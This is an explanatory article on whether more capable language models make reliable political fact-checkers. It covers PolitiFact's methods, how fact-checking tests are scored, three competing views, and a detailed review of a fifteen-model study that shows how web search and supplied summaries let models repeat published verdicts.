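# Whether more capable language models become reliable political fact-checkers

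## What political fact-checking asks of a language model

Political fact-checking means finding out whether a claim made in public life is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. Newspapers have long checked their own reporters' copy before printing it. Over the past twenty years, a separate trade has grown in which independent organisations check what politicians, campaign groups and social media users say. The best known in the United States is PolitiFact, which began in 2007 and popularised graded verdicts, with ratings from True to Pants on Fire.

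Checking a single claim can take several hours or even days, according to Quelle and Bovet (2023) in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, and there are far more claims than checkers. Many people now ask a large language model instead, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. These programs have learned from an enormous body of text to write a reply to whatever a user types. On X, users can mention a chatbot such as Grok or Perplexity under a post and get an immediate reply, as He, Horne and Nevo (2026) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. Language models have improved very quickly at most tasks, but whether they have improved as much at fact-checking depends partly on what the job involves.

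### How a professional checks a claim

Fact-checkers in different countries follow broadly similar routines. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) groups the routine into four steps: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing up the result. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated fact-checking, lists nine stages because it separates some jobs that are easy to overlook, such as putting a claim into checkable form and correcting a verdict after publication. PolitiFact publishes its rules, which makes it a convenient example of the steps in order.

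Fact-checkers first have to choose which statements to check. PolitiFact's staff look through speeches, advertisements, interviews and posts for statements that rest on a verifiable fact. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), they leave opinions alone, allow for some exaggeration, and prefer significant claims that are likely to spread and to make an ordinary person wonder whether they are true. "Taxes doubled under this governor" would qualify, but "Taxes are too high" would not because it is an opinion.

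The checker then has to decide what the claim means, which can determine the verdict before any research begins. In 2012 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, said that someone had told him Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. As Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, pointed out, someone probably did tell Reid that. But listeners understood him to mean that Romney had paid no taxes, and nobody had produced evidence for that. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire. Two of its rules support that rating. Checkers consider the point the speaker was trying to make as well as the exact words, and the speaker has the burden of proof. A checker who tested only the literal sentence could reach a very different verdict without making a factual error.

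*PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) sets out how PolitiFact's reporters gather evidence. The reporter asks the speaker for the basis of the claim, looks for earlier fact-checks, and runs many searches with different wording. The reporter then searches specialised databases, some of them behind paywalls, before consulting experts with differing views and then books. The final item is the question "What else?" Much of the evidence gathered this way does not appear in an ordinary web search.

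*Anatomy of a fact check*, an ethnography of working fact-checkers, describes verification as checking whether official figures, documents and expert accounts fit together with the claim. Direct observation is rarely enough. PolitiFact also judges a statement by the information available when the speaker made it, so later events that bear out a claim do not make its rating True.

WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019) describes the final step, a vote. The reporter proposes a rating and settles it with an editor, who takes the piece to two more editors. They discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements before. Two of the three editors' votes decide the rating. The published article lists its sources, and the panel meets again if a serious error comes to light.

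### The PolitiFact scale

PolitiFact chose a graded scale, with six verdicts, because truth in politics "is not black and white" (Adair, 2007, *Behind the Meter*).

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarifying or adding to |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or strips away context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
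| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous too |

Choosing between neighboring PolitiFact ratings takes judgment as well as facts. A fact-checker has to decide how much an omission matters to choose between Mostly True and Half True, and whether a claim is ridiculous to choose between False and Pants on Fire. An interview published by the American Press Institute shows that PolitiFact's own editors sometimes disagree about whether a claim is Half True or Mostly True.

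The distinctions can be as fine as how much weight to give one word, as one of Quelle and Bovet's examples shows. Donald Trump said that the Obama administration gave Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". A language model with access to Google found that the payment was real but that people disputed the word "ransom", and it answered Half True. PolitiFact's reporters also found that the payment was real, and that Iran had released American prisoners the same day. Experts told them that this did not amount to ransom, and they chose Mostly False.

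### What a chatbot takes on

Someone who asks a chatbot "is this true?" has already chosen the claim to check. The chatbot has to work out what the claim means, often from a single sentence without the surrounding speech. It draws evidence from what it retained in training or, if it can search, from web pages. It then weighs that evidence, gives a verdict and writes a justification, all within one reply. In an ordinary chat, it does not contact the speaker's press office or interview an expert, no panel of editors votes on the verdict, and nobody sends the user a correction later.

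Kekatos and colleagues found the same gaps in purpose-built systems. Few of them put a claim into checkable form or revise a published verdict, and most keep no record that would let someone else check which document the verdict was based on. A test that gives a model a claim already in checkable form and asks for a label therefore covers only the middle of a fact-checker's job, though most users want that part.

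Researchers first automated fact-checking in pieces. ClaimBuster, a system from 2017, chained together components that monitored text, spotted claims worth checking, matched them to existing fact-checks and looked for evidence. LIAR, a dataset from the same year, collected short statements, each labelled with one of PolitiFact's six ratings, for training and comparing programs. FEVER, in 2018, set a narrower task in which people wrote simple factual claims and software had to find Wikipedia passages that supported or refuted them. General-purpose language models then allowed one system to do the whole job. In 2023 Quelle and Bovet tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating. In one condition the model wrote its own Google queries, read the results, decided whether to search again, and gave a verdict with its sources.

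### Four set-ups

Researchers who test language models on political claims vary what the model has to work with, and scores from different set-ups answer different questions.

In the simplest set-up, the model receives only the claim and its speaker, with no search tool or documents. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt to compare fifteen models in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked each model for a fact-check, listed the six verdicts with PolitiFact's definitions, and added a seventh option, "Not enough information", so that the model could abstain.

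A reasoning model can take the same prompt. Its developer has trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, which may help it detect a claim with two parts or a percentage that cannot be right. Reasoning alone does not let the model look anything up.

A model with web search can look for pages while it answers. PolitiFact's articles are on the open web, so a model that searches for an old claim may find the published fact-check and repeat its verdict. DeVerna and colleagues left the search tools on their default settings, while Quelle and Bovet removed PolitiFact from the search results, which forced the model to work from other sources. High scores with default settings show that a model can find a fact-check, which is useful to a reader, but not that it can produce one.

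In the set-up with supplied evidence, the system's builders choose documents and place them in the prompt, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software compares the claim with the entries in a database and copies the closest ones into the prompt. The database can hold anything from raw statistics to finished fact-checks. DeVerna and colleagues filled theirs with summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, each with PolitiFact's verdict attached, and gave the models three, six or nine summaries per claim. This is close to the most helpful evidence anyone could supply, so the test was easier than one using budget tables would be.

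### What "general capability" covers

General capability means a model's overall strength across tasks. Developers raise it in several ways, and three of them could affect fact-checking quite differently.

One way to make a language model more capable is to make it larger. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta's Llama 3.2 models included versions with roughly 3, 11 and 90 billion of them. Larger models tend to retain more from their training text, including the obscure facts that political claims often involve.

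A new generation of model, such as GPT-4 after GPT-3.5, usually has different training text, a later cutoff date for that text, different training methods and often a different size, so a better score has no single obvious cause. The later cutoff alone can raise the score, because the newer model's training text may include reports of events, and even fact-checks, that did not exist when its predecessor was trained.

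Reasoning lets a model do more work when it answers, but it doesn't supply new facts. If a claim depends on a state's budget for one year and the model never learned the figure, more reasoning won't produce it, though a larger or newer model might know it. If the figure is already in the prompt and the claim is about spending per resident, reasoning may be what the model needs. Comparing models built on the same base, such as DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, is therefore more informative about reasoning than comparing two unrelated models, which may also differ in what they know.

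### Scoring the answers

Most of these tests take PolitiFact's published verdict, one of six possible ratings, as the right answer and measure how well the model's labels match it.

| PolitiFact's verdict | Model's two answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True, Mostly True | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mostly True | Mostly True, Half True | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half True | Half True, Mostly False | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
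| Mostly False | Mostly False, False | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False | False, False | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pants on Fire | Pants on Fire, False | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Precision asks how trustworthy a label is when the model uses it. The model answered False four times and PolitiFact agreed twice, so precision for False is 0.50. Recall asks how many of the claims that deserve a label receive it. Both of PolitiFact's False claims did, so recall is 1.00. F1 combines the two:

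F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In the tests by DeVerna and colleagues, the smallest Llama 3.2 model, working alone, almost never labeled a claim True but was right when it did. Its precision on True claims was 1.00 and its recall rounded to 0.00, so its F1 was close to zero, although a plain average of the two would be 0.50. Abstaining also lowers F1, but less severely, because it reduces recall without changing precision.

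Macro F1 is the average of the six F1 scores, which is 0.58 here. Each verdict counts equally, regardless of how many claims received it, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common verdict. Of the 6,137 claims in DeVerna and colleagues' main comparison, PolitiFact had rated 1,931 False. A program that always answered False would be right on 31 percent of the claims but have a macro F1 of only 0.08.

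In the worked example, the model makes five mistakes, each one step away from PolitiFact's verdict. Six-label scoring ignores how close they are, so rating a True claim Mostly True counts as a miss, just as rating it Pants on Fire would. If the top three verdicts are counted as true and the bottom three as false, the only remaining mistake is a Half True claim that the model called Mostly False. Macro F1 rises to 0.92 with the same answers. Part of the rise comes from the task being easier, since random guessing on evenly spread claims scores about 0.17 with six labels and 0.50 with two.

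Real results show the same gap. In Quelle and Bovet's test, GPT-4 without search placed 92 percent of Pants on Fire claims on the false side but gave the exact verdict for only 29 percent. It placed 71 percent of True claims on the true side and gave the exact verdict for 22 percent. A reported accuracy of 70 percent on political claims therefore means little unless the reader knows how many labels the model had to choose from.

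Researchers sometimes have to collapse verdicts into fewer categories, because fact-checking organisations use different scales with no agreed way to convert between them. When Quelle and Bovet compared claims in many languages, they had to sort 468 different verdicts into four categories. But collapsing discards the middle distinctions. A reader who is told that a claim is "true" when PolitiFact rated it Half True doesn't learn that the claim is only partly accurate, which is what the fact-check was meant to show.

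### What a wrong verdict does to readers

Two studies have measured what happens when an AI fact-checker gets it wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans forty political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it had called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about the other 13. On average, these fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false, whereas fact-checks by humans did. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 percentage points compared with people who saw no fact-check. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 points. Both figures are rough because the first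 is based on only four headlines and the second on two.

A newer and better-equipped model made far fewer mistakes, but people were still swayed by it when it was wrong. In two experiments, He and colleagues had a total of 705 Americans discuss headlines with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, searched the web and had been given a left-wing or right-wing slant. Between 80 and 91 percent of the verdicts were correct, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headlines were true. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the discussion. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point when the chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about as much when the chatbot wrongly called it false. Trust in a false headline also rose when the chatbot called it true, by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. Whether the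 chatbot seemed to share the participant's politics mostly made little difference.

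## Three answers to whether capability will be enough

People who build and study language models disagree about what would make the models dependable on political claims. On the capability view, each larger or newer model will check claims better until models are reliable. On the evidence view, a model can only be as good as the information it has, so better search tools and more published fact-checks matter more than a better model. The more sceptical no-verdict view holds that many political claims have no settled verdict for a model to learn. Few writers hold any of these views in pure form, but the views lead to quite different expectations of what will happen as models improve.

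### The case that capability will suffice

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came close to stating the capability view outright when it released its Grok 3 model in February 2025. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the company called Grok 3 "maximally truth-seeking", and Musk said that xAI had used ten times as much computing power to train it as for the previous model. The benchmarks that the magazine mentions were in mathematics, expert reasoning and coding. Anyone who takes them as evidence about truth-seeking is assuming that strength in those subjects carries over to public disputes.

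Other writers start from the effect of chatbots on public opinion. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" because they shift influence back towards experts. (Williams coined the word in a March 2026 essay, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*.) Matthews's *Pro-social media* explains why different chatbots might move opinion in the same direction. Companies train their models on very similar text, so the models "converge on a certain view of reality", and they often stick to it when the user would rather hear something else. The R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* argues that AI could "democratize verification", since human checkers can only get to a fraction of public statements.

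A general tendency towards expert opinion doesn't guarantee the right verdict on a particular claim, though. For the capability view to hold, better models must also know the relevant facts and weigh them well. Research from 2026 gives partial support for thinking they will.

### Larger models recall more facts

A model working alone can only check a claim against what it retained from training. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how much more models retain as they grow. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and received 8,913 references. References are convenient for this purpose because software can look them up. A program compared each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with public databases, and a language model judged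 whether the reference was on topic. Together these checks gave a quality score from 0 to 1.

The main analysis used 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Quality rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size, which means that each tenfold increase in size added a similar amount. In three of the four families, that amount was between 0.22 and 0.24. Models also did better on topics that people had written more about. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a stand-in, and combined the two effects in one formula:

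quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and γ is a constant. The function σ bends a straight line into an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The best fit had α = 1.48 and β = 0.46, so making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,600. Model size and topic together accounted for 60 percent of the variation in scores.

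Because the curve is S-shaped, extra model size helps more on some topics than on others. A tenfold increase in size would raise a score from 0.32 to 0.68 on a topic in the middle of the curve, but only from 0.90 to 0.98 on a topic that the model already handles well.

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by interference. A model has to store more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. The model recalls a fact if its trace is strong enough to stand out from this interference. Repetition in the training text strengthens the trace, and extra parameters reduce the interference. Larger models should therefore recall rarer facts, and they did. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version.

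This supports the capability view on well-covered subjects, but much less so on obscure ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. Many political claims are about similarly obscure subjects, such as what one county spent on its schools in one year.

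The exact figures may not carry over to politics, since the study covered only scholarly references in English. It was also observational, and larger models often have better training data. Still, the study is more relevant than some older evidence of a hard ceiling. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions stayed at about 20 percent while models grew to 30 billion parameters. Marín ran the tests in January 2024 on two model families that were already old, and left open whether other models would behave the same way.

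### Verifying a fact is easier than stating it

A fact-checker rarely has to produce a fact unaided, because the claim already proposes one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that this makes the task easier for a language model. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of those facts. As training went on, they asked each model to state the fact (what cures this disease?) and, separately, to verify it (does this drug cure it?).

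All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they learned to state them. At some points in training, a model could verify the facts well above chance but state almost none of them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated material, the ability to state the facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap in commercial models, using real facts that get different amounts of coverage: share index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT 5.4, on a low reasoning setting, was right half the time when asked for the score of a professional basketball game from around 2013. When the question proposed a score, the model accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, if two people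 disagreed about a score and one of them was right, the model would accept only the correct score about 70 percent of the time and only the wrong score about 2 percent of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

So a test that asks models to state facts will underestimate how well they can check them. But when the researchers retrained models on a changed answer in the same experiments, the models stated the new answer and still accepted the old one. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a milder form of this problem with the weekly US singles chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the chart position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. Politicians often quote figures that used to be right, and a model that accepts both the old figure and the new one would miss the error.

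More reasoning did not meaningfully improve accuracy on these facts, which is what one would expect if reasoning adds no information. The experiments also tested only facts that fit in one short sentence. Checking a claim that spending per pupil has fallen faster than in neighbouring states requires several such facts, a calculation, and a decision about which states count as neighbours.

### Forecasting as a test of judgement

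Even a model with an excellent memory has to weigh incomplete evidence. Forecasting is a useful test of this because nobody can look up the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and a panel of professional forecasters give probabilities for some of the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

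The two sides are now almost level. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. It had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws that judgement and says that they are now close. (De Neufville has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

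Results on a separate benchmark are similar but harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at forecasting. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the harder-looking questions are easy to answer from sports databases or climate records, and that the institute has not explored whether the top systems forecast independently or draw on prediction-market prices. Similarly, when a fact-checking test allows web search and the verdict is already online, a system may be finding the verdict rather than checking the claim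 itself.

The Metaculus results make it hard to argue that AI systems lack the judgement for political questions. But they don't show that capability is enough by itself, because the best bots also do a lot of research. The winner in spring 2026 gathered material from a news service and several AI search tools before forecasting, although Metaculus cautions against crediting the win to any one part of the system. The best bots also aren't typical, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer round finished 12 points behind the professionals. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a claim has no reason to expect top-ten performance.

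Forecasting questions are also easier to score than political claims, because Metaculus writes down in advance exactly what will count as a yes, and a politician's claim comes with no such rules.

### The case that evidence is the limit

DeVerna and colleagues came to the evidence view after testing fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims. They write that "fact-checking may not be a task that can be automatically resolved" as models become more capable in general, and they urge developers to get high-quality fact-checks into web search. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, which describes the same study, calls a curated database of evidence "currently the most promising approach". It also says such a database would be hard to build at scale because it would have to cover many topics, stay up to date and handle conflicting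 sources.

This position reflects a broader theory. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as a way to use "information other humans have accumulated". They compare models to writing, print and internet search. If they are right, a model is more like a very good library than a reporter, and nobody can use it to look up what a ministry spent last month until someone has found out and written it down.

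The argument is strongest for events that happened after a model's training ended. Extra parameters won't help a model without access to outside sources check a claim about a vote held this morning. For obscure older facts, more parameters would help in principle, but looking the fact up is far cheaper than building a model thirty times larger. Smith and colleagues themselves recommend retrieval for the rarest topics. Some of the evidence PolitiFact's reporters gather isn't on the open web, so a model that can search only public pages may lack the document that would settle a claim.

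Supporters of the capability view can fairly reply that finding and using evidence is itself a skill. A better model can write better queries, read a budget table correctly, and notice that five news stories all rely on the same press release. Davidson and colleagues add that a model that retrieves several candidate answers still has to verify them to choose between them. Capability therefore still matters when a model uses retrieval, and a weak model may do badly even with excellent documents.

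Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which is about tools that help people find out what is true, argues that model quality was the main obstacle to building such tools two years earlier. It says current models are good enough for many useful tools, so the effort put into building them has become a bigger constraint. That fits the evidence view fairly well, though Forethought still expects model quality to limit how good the tools can get.

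If the evidence view is right, AI fact-checkers will still need human ones, because the most useful document for checking a claim is often a published fact-check, and someone has to do the reporting for it.

### The case that there is no settled verdict

On the no-verdict view, a model could have and understand every relevant document and still have no correct label to find. Suppose a governor says, "We have cut unemployment by a third." The rate was 6 percent when the governor took office, rose to 9 percent in a recession a year later, and is now back at 6 percent. Unemployment has fallen by a third from its peak but not at all since the governor took office. Nobody disputes the figures, but the verdict depends on which baseline a listener would assume and on how much credit "we have cut" gives the governor for a recovery that may have happened anyway.

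Wording can matter just as much, as it did with the "ransom" payment to Iran, and so can the weight a checker gives to an omission. Informed people disagree about these contested claims even when they share the same evidence. More facts or better arithmetic won't necessarily resolve their disagreement, and philosophers still dispute how far fact-checking can settle such claims.

This makes it unclear what a model learns when it trains on fact-checkers' verdicts. A capable model could raise its score by learning the habits of PolitiFact's editors and predicting their ratings, but people who reject PolitiFact's choice of baseline would have no new reason to accept its verdicts.

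Some writers go further and argue that people establish truth through argument, which a machine's answer can't replace. In *on Grok, other LLMs, and epistemology*, Greenhalgh rejects the belief, which Greenhalgh attributes to Musk, that a language model can produce self-evident truths. Greenhalgh, a social scientist, wants people to focus on "the processes by which we argue and determine what truth is", and gives the scientific consensus on climate change as an example of what conflict can produce. An essay in Prospect makes a similar complaint about Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. The essayist found an invented book subtitle in an entry and suggested a correction with a source, but Grok checked the correction and made the change itself. The essayist thinks this downgrades the "complex interpersonal work of establishing consensus".

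These objections are weaker once a dispute has been settled. If scientists have reached a consensus on the climate, a model can learn it from what they wrote, however much conflict came first. Many political claims, such as a misquoted budget total, are also plainly wrong and need no debate about framing. The no-verdict view is most convincing for claims whose facts are clear but whose meaning is ambiguous. Even then, a model could usefully explain that the governor's claim holds from one starting date but not from another, though it couldn't reduce that explanation to a single label that everyone ought to accept.

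Agreement between models would not answer the objection either. Matthews expects models to converge because they learn from similar text, but similar text can also lead them to the same mistakes. In Davidson and colleagues' tests on share index prices, OpenAI's and Google's models were each right more than 90 percent of the time, yet they were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. If models can share errors about a published price, their agreement on a contested claim is weak evidence that they are right.

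### Where the views part

The three views overlap in much of what they predict. Under all three, a larger model will know more plain facts, and a model with web search will do well on already-checked claims, meaning those with a public fact-check it can find. High scores on old PolitiFact claims therefore do little to show which view is right.

The capability and evidence views lead to different predictions about new claims that have no published fact-check yet. If capability is enough, a strong model should be able to work out an answer from statistics, transcripts and news reports, and be nearly as accurate as it is on old claims. If evidence is the limit, accuracy should fall when there is no fact-check and recover as reporting appears. Both views could be partly right, because a better model can do more with limited evidence but still fail when there is none.

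To test the no-verdict view, researchers would have to give capable models, or human checkers, the same documents and see whether they still disagree. Most disagreement should disappear if either the capability view or the evidence view is right, but disagreement on contested claims should persist if the no-verdict view is right.

| Case | Capability will suffice | Evidence is the limit | No settled verdict |
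|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model alone | Steady gains as the model recalls more facts | Small gains on obscure claims, and none on events after training | Gains on plain facts, but little change on disputes over framing |
| Search on an already-checked claim | High accuracy, and higher still with a better model | High accuracy if the search finds the fact-check | Close match to the published verdict, because the model repeats it |
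| Search on a new claim | Nearly as accurate as on old claims, with the gap closing as models improve | A clear drop until someone publishes the evidence | Good results on simple figures, mixed results where framing decides |
| A contested claim | Better models converge on the best-supported verdict | Models converge once they have the same good documents | Disagreement continues with the same documents and better models |

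## The PolitiFact test of fifteen models

In November 2025, DeVerna and colleagues, four researchers at Stanford and three other American universities, released one of the most direct tests of whether better models make better political fact-checkers. They gave fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek the same claims from PolitiFact's archive and compared the answers with PolitiFact's verdicts. Some models worked alone, while others could reason at length or search the web. The researchers also tested every model with summaries of PolitiFact's own articles in the prompt. They published the final version in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe the models of December 2026.

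### How the test worked

The researchers collected PolitiFact's archive from its launch in 2007 to October 2024, which gave them more than 24,000 usable claims. One was former vice president Mike Pence's remark that American abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False. Another, rated False, was a Facebook rumour that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland.

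Testing every model on every claim would have been expensive, so the researchers took a random sample of claims from each year. The scores below come from the 6,137 claims on which every model returned a usable answer. When the researchers ran the cheaper models on about twice as many claims, their scores barely changed.

Each claim went to the model in a fresh conversation. The model could abstain, but only an exact match with PolitiFact's verdict counted as correct.

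For the runs with supplied evidence, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a one-paragraph summary of each PolitiFact article. Two people compared 100 of these summaries with the articles. One found all of them faithful, and the other found small inaccuracies in three. For each claim, software then placed the closest summaries in the prompt.

### Models working alone

| Company | Model | Macro F1, model alone |
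|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.26 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.25 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 |

All nine standard models did badly. Random guessing among the six verdicts would score about 0.16 on these claims, so the two smaller Llama models did no better than chance. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 27 percent of the claims, fewer than the 31 percent a program would match by calling every claim False.

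Larger models usually did slightly better. The largest Llama model has thirty times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 0.06 higher. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 0.03. Google's Flash beat the larger Pro, but Pro was an experimental release, and the two were closer in plain accuracy, at 32 and 29 percent.

Smith and colleagues found that size had a much stronger effect on the recall of scholarly references, but choosing among six verdicts takes more than recalling a relevant fact. For example, a model that recalls the right budget figure must still classify the claim as Half True or Mostly False.

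The smallest Llama model seems to have barely distinguished between claims. Its scores for each verdict imply that it labeled roughly 70 percent of the claims Mostly False. It therefore caught 78 percent of the claims that PolitiFact had rated Mostly False, but it was right only 17 percent of the time when it used that label.

### Adding reasoning or web search

| What the researchers added | Model | Macro F1 without it | Macro F1 with it |
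|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | OpenAI o1, compared with GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning | OpenAI o3-mini, compared with GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, compared with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, compared with Flash | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Web search | GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Web search | GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Web search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 |
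| Web search | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Reasoning raised the score in three of the four comparisons, by about 0.06 on average, and lowered it slightly in the fourth. OpenAI's o1 did best without outside information, matching PolitiFact on 42 percent of the claims. DeepSeek's two models share a base, and R1, the reasoning model, scored 0.06 higher than the other. That gain is too large to be luck with more than 6,000 claims, but R1 was still wrong about most of them.

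Web search made a far bigger difference to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o's score nearly tripled, and GPT-4o mini's more than doubled. Google's models did slightly worse with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in only 14 of 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking never gave one. A model can search without citing anything, but the low scores suggest that these models found little of use or rarely searched. The Gemini results come from the default search settings, so they give ordinary users reason for caution, but they don't show how well a Google model would have done if given the right pages.

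### What the search models cited

OpenAI's search models usually gave sources, and they cited PolitiFact more than any other site. GPT-4o linked to at least one page in 64 percent of its answers, and in 46 percent it linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim being checked. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 63 and 44 percent. When a model linked to that article, it had probably retrieved the verdict the researchers used to grade its answer.

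A rough calculation suggests that copying from PolitiFact could account for nearly all of GPT-4o mini's improvement with search, but is less likely to account for all of GPT-4o's. If every answer that linked to the matching PolitiFact article was correct, GPT-4o must also have been right on at least 57 percent of the other claims to reach its overall 77 percent with search. That is about twice its success rate without search. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini gives about 30 percent, barely above its 27 percent without search. However, GPT-4o may have read PolitiFact's article without linking to it, or copied from another fact-checker.

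GPT-4o scored 0.76 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.57, although their links suggest that they found the matching article about equally often. The stronger model seems to have made better use of similar search results.

Both models relied most on fact-checking sites, including FactCheck.org and Snopes, then on news organisations such as the Associated Press and CNN, and then on government sites. DeVerna and colleagues checked the cited sites against ratings from NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites for reliability. Nearly 99 percent of the sources counted as generally credible, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center.

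The sources the models cited also leaned left. The researchers measured this by which Twitter users shared links to each site between 2011 and 2022. A site scores −1 if only Democrats shared it and +1 if only Republicans did. The most common score among the citations was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own, and the lean remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They call this "a strong liberal bias", but the measure shows only who shares a site, not whether its reporting is slanted. They also acknowledge that accuracy and political leaning may be correlated among news sources, in which case a model that chose sources only for accuracy would still favor left-leaning ones. Even so, a Republican who checks the links may trust the answer less.

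### What the summaries changed

Adding summaries of PolitiFact's articles to the prompt raised scores much more than reasoning did, and more than search did for most models. With six summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90, o1 0.91 and DeepSeek-V3 0.89. GPT-4o with both summaries and web search reached 0.92, the best result in the study. Most models scored about the same with three, six or nine summaries.

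DeVerna and colleagues put the average improvement at 233 percent. This figure is a poor guide to the models' final scores, because percentage gains are largest where starting scores are lowest. The 11-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 336 percent but reached only 0.64. GPT-4o with search improved by 21 percent because it started at 0.76.

The researchers conclude that the key limitation of language models is "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", rather than how they reason. This is a strong form of the evidence view. Whether the experiment supports it depends on what the summaries contained.

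### Copying the verdict

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. When the software supplied six summaries, they included the one about the claim being checked 98 percent of the time. A model could therefore get a high score by finding the right summary and repeating its label, without weighing any evidence. Deleting the label would not have fully solved the problem, because GPT-3.5 was given the verdict before it wrote each summary and was instructed to focus on the article's main conclusion.

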